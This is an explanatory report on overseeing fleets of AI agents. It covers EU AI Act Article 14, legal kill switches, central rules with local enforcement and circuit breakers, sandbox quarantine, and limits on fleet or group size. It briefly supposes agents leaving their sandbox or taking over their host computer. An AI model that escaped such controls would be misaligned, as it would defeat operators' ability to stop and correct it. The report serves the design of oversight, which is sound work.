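Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override the system's output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 14 sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee.

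The duty does not apply yet because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not all are high-risk. An agent that decides university admissions would probably be covered, while one that repairs software builds probably would not.

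Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each human party has a distinct role. An agent that starts sub-agents and hires outside help may break all three assumptions. A stop button that halted only the first agent in a group of 31 would be a poor way to satisfy Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that regulators, who check systems only periodically, lack the tools to monitor agents and intervene.

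*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that existing law already gives companies a reason to build a way to stop their agents. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm it could prevent. The paper concludes that a responsible director could not approve an agent without a "legal kill switch", meaning some way to limit and revoke its authority. This conclusion is not a settled rule, and it supports the legal architecture that the paper proposes.

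On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit covers the attack on Hugging Face and also alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety. The court may soon clarify a developer's duties, but its ruling may not address the duties of a business that only uses someone else's agents.

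### Central rules with local enforcement

An operator can keep the rules central without sending every action to the centre for a decision. Suppose the finance department sets a limit of $500 per payment. The operator signs the rule and copies it to every harness, which blocks larger payments by itself. This local check is fast and keeps working if the central server fails. But if all 10,000 agents in the example fleet each make a permitted payment of $400, they spend $4 million. A central circuit breaker could add up the payments and suspend all payments once the total passed $100,000.

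| Event | Purely central | Purely distributed | Central rules and breaker, local enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent breaks a known rule | The centre blocks it after a short delay | Its local guard blocks it | Its harness blocks it |
| Many permitted actions add up to harm | The centre can see the total | No guard sees the total | The breaker stops them |
| The central server fails | All agents stop or lose protection | Nothing changes | Local rules work until permissions expire, but the breaker is off |
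| Someone writes a bad rule | It affects every agent | It affects one group | It affects every agent |

The mixed design handles the first three events well, but it is no safer than a central one when the rule is wrong. The operator could reduce that risk by requiring a second person to approve each rule, or by letting local teams make rules stricter but not looser.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safeguards, describes a similar arrangement. People set an agent's goals, constraints and budgets, which controls around the agent enforce at each stage of its work. For example, software checks the plan against the constraints before the agent acts, then permission gates and a sandbox restrict its actions. *Swarms are For Agents, Not Just Drones* (Van Roo, 2025) proposes that the US government build a "control plane" that gives every agent an identity,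 applies a narrow permission to each tool call and includes a kill switch. Van Roo runs a company that sells AI software for defence and discloses this commercial interest.

NVIDIA launched a commercial product with some of these features, the Open Agent Safety Platform, in September 2026. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the platform confines each agent to its own sandbox and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The quarantine runs on separate hardware, so an agent that took over the computer it runs on would not automatically control the quarantine too.

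In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, groups that combined a central orchestrator with direct contact between agents completed slightly fewer tasks and needed more turns than purely central groups or groups of equals. The comparison is indirect because the experiments measured ordinary work rather than safety, and mixed two ways of communicating rather than separating rule-making from enforcement. The results are a reason not to assume that a mixed design combines the advantages of the other two, but they don't show which design is safest.

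### Limiting the number of agents

Tom Davenport's *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (September 2026) proposes limiting the number of agents instead. Halving the example fleet to 5,000 would halve its actions and cut the possible pairs of agents from about 50 million to 12.5 million. It would also make a complete inventory easier to keep. But IBM cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028.

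A limit on the number of agents alone is easy to get around. If an operator replaced 10,000 agents with 1,000 that each took ten times as many actions, reviewers would still face 5 million actions a day. The limits that Reid and colleagues suggest for sub-agents therefore also cover requests to outside services and the use of computing power. Enforcing any of these limits requires someone to count agents across the whole company, which adds another central function.

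The main drawback of a strict cap on the number of agents is that work would take longer. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Such a cap would have ruled out that approach. But the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly make work faster, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly. If so, a cap would delay many results without preventing them. Naam concedes that the experimental data are limited.

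In some tasks, a smaller group may do better. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes a test by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard, in which each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 agents did best. Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. Writing for NTT Research, Shaw (2026) concludes in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* that adding agents generally makes results worse past a certain number. This one guessing game can't show what that number is for other tasks.

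An operator could therefore limit the size of each group instead of the size of the fleet. If the 10,000 agents worked in 625 separate groups of 16, only 75,000 pairs could communicate, instead of about 50 million. The fleet could still do as many separate tasks at once, but the operator could no longer put thousands of agents on one problem. The limit would also work only if the operator kept the groups apart, which OpenAI failed to do in July.
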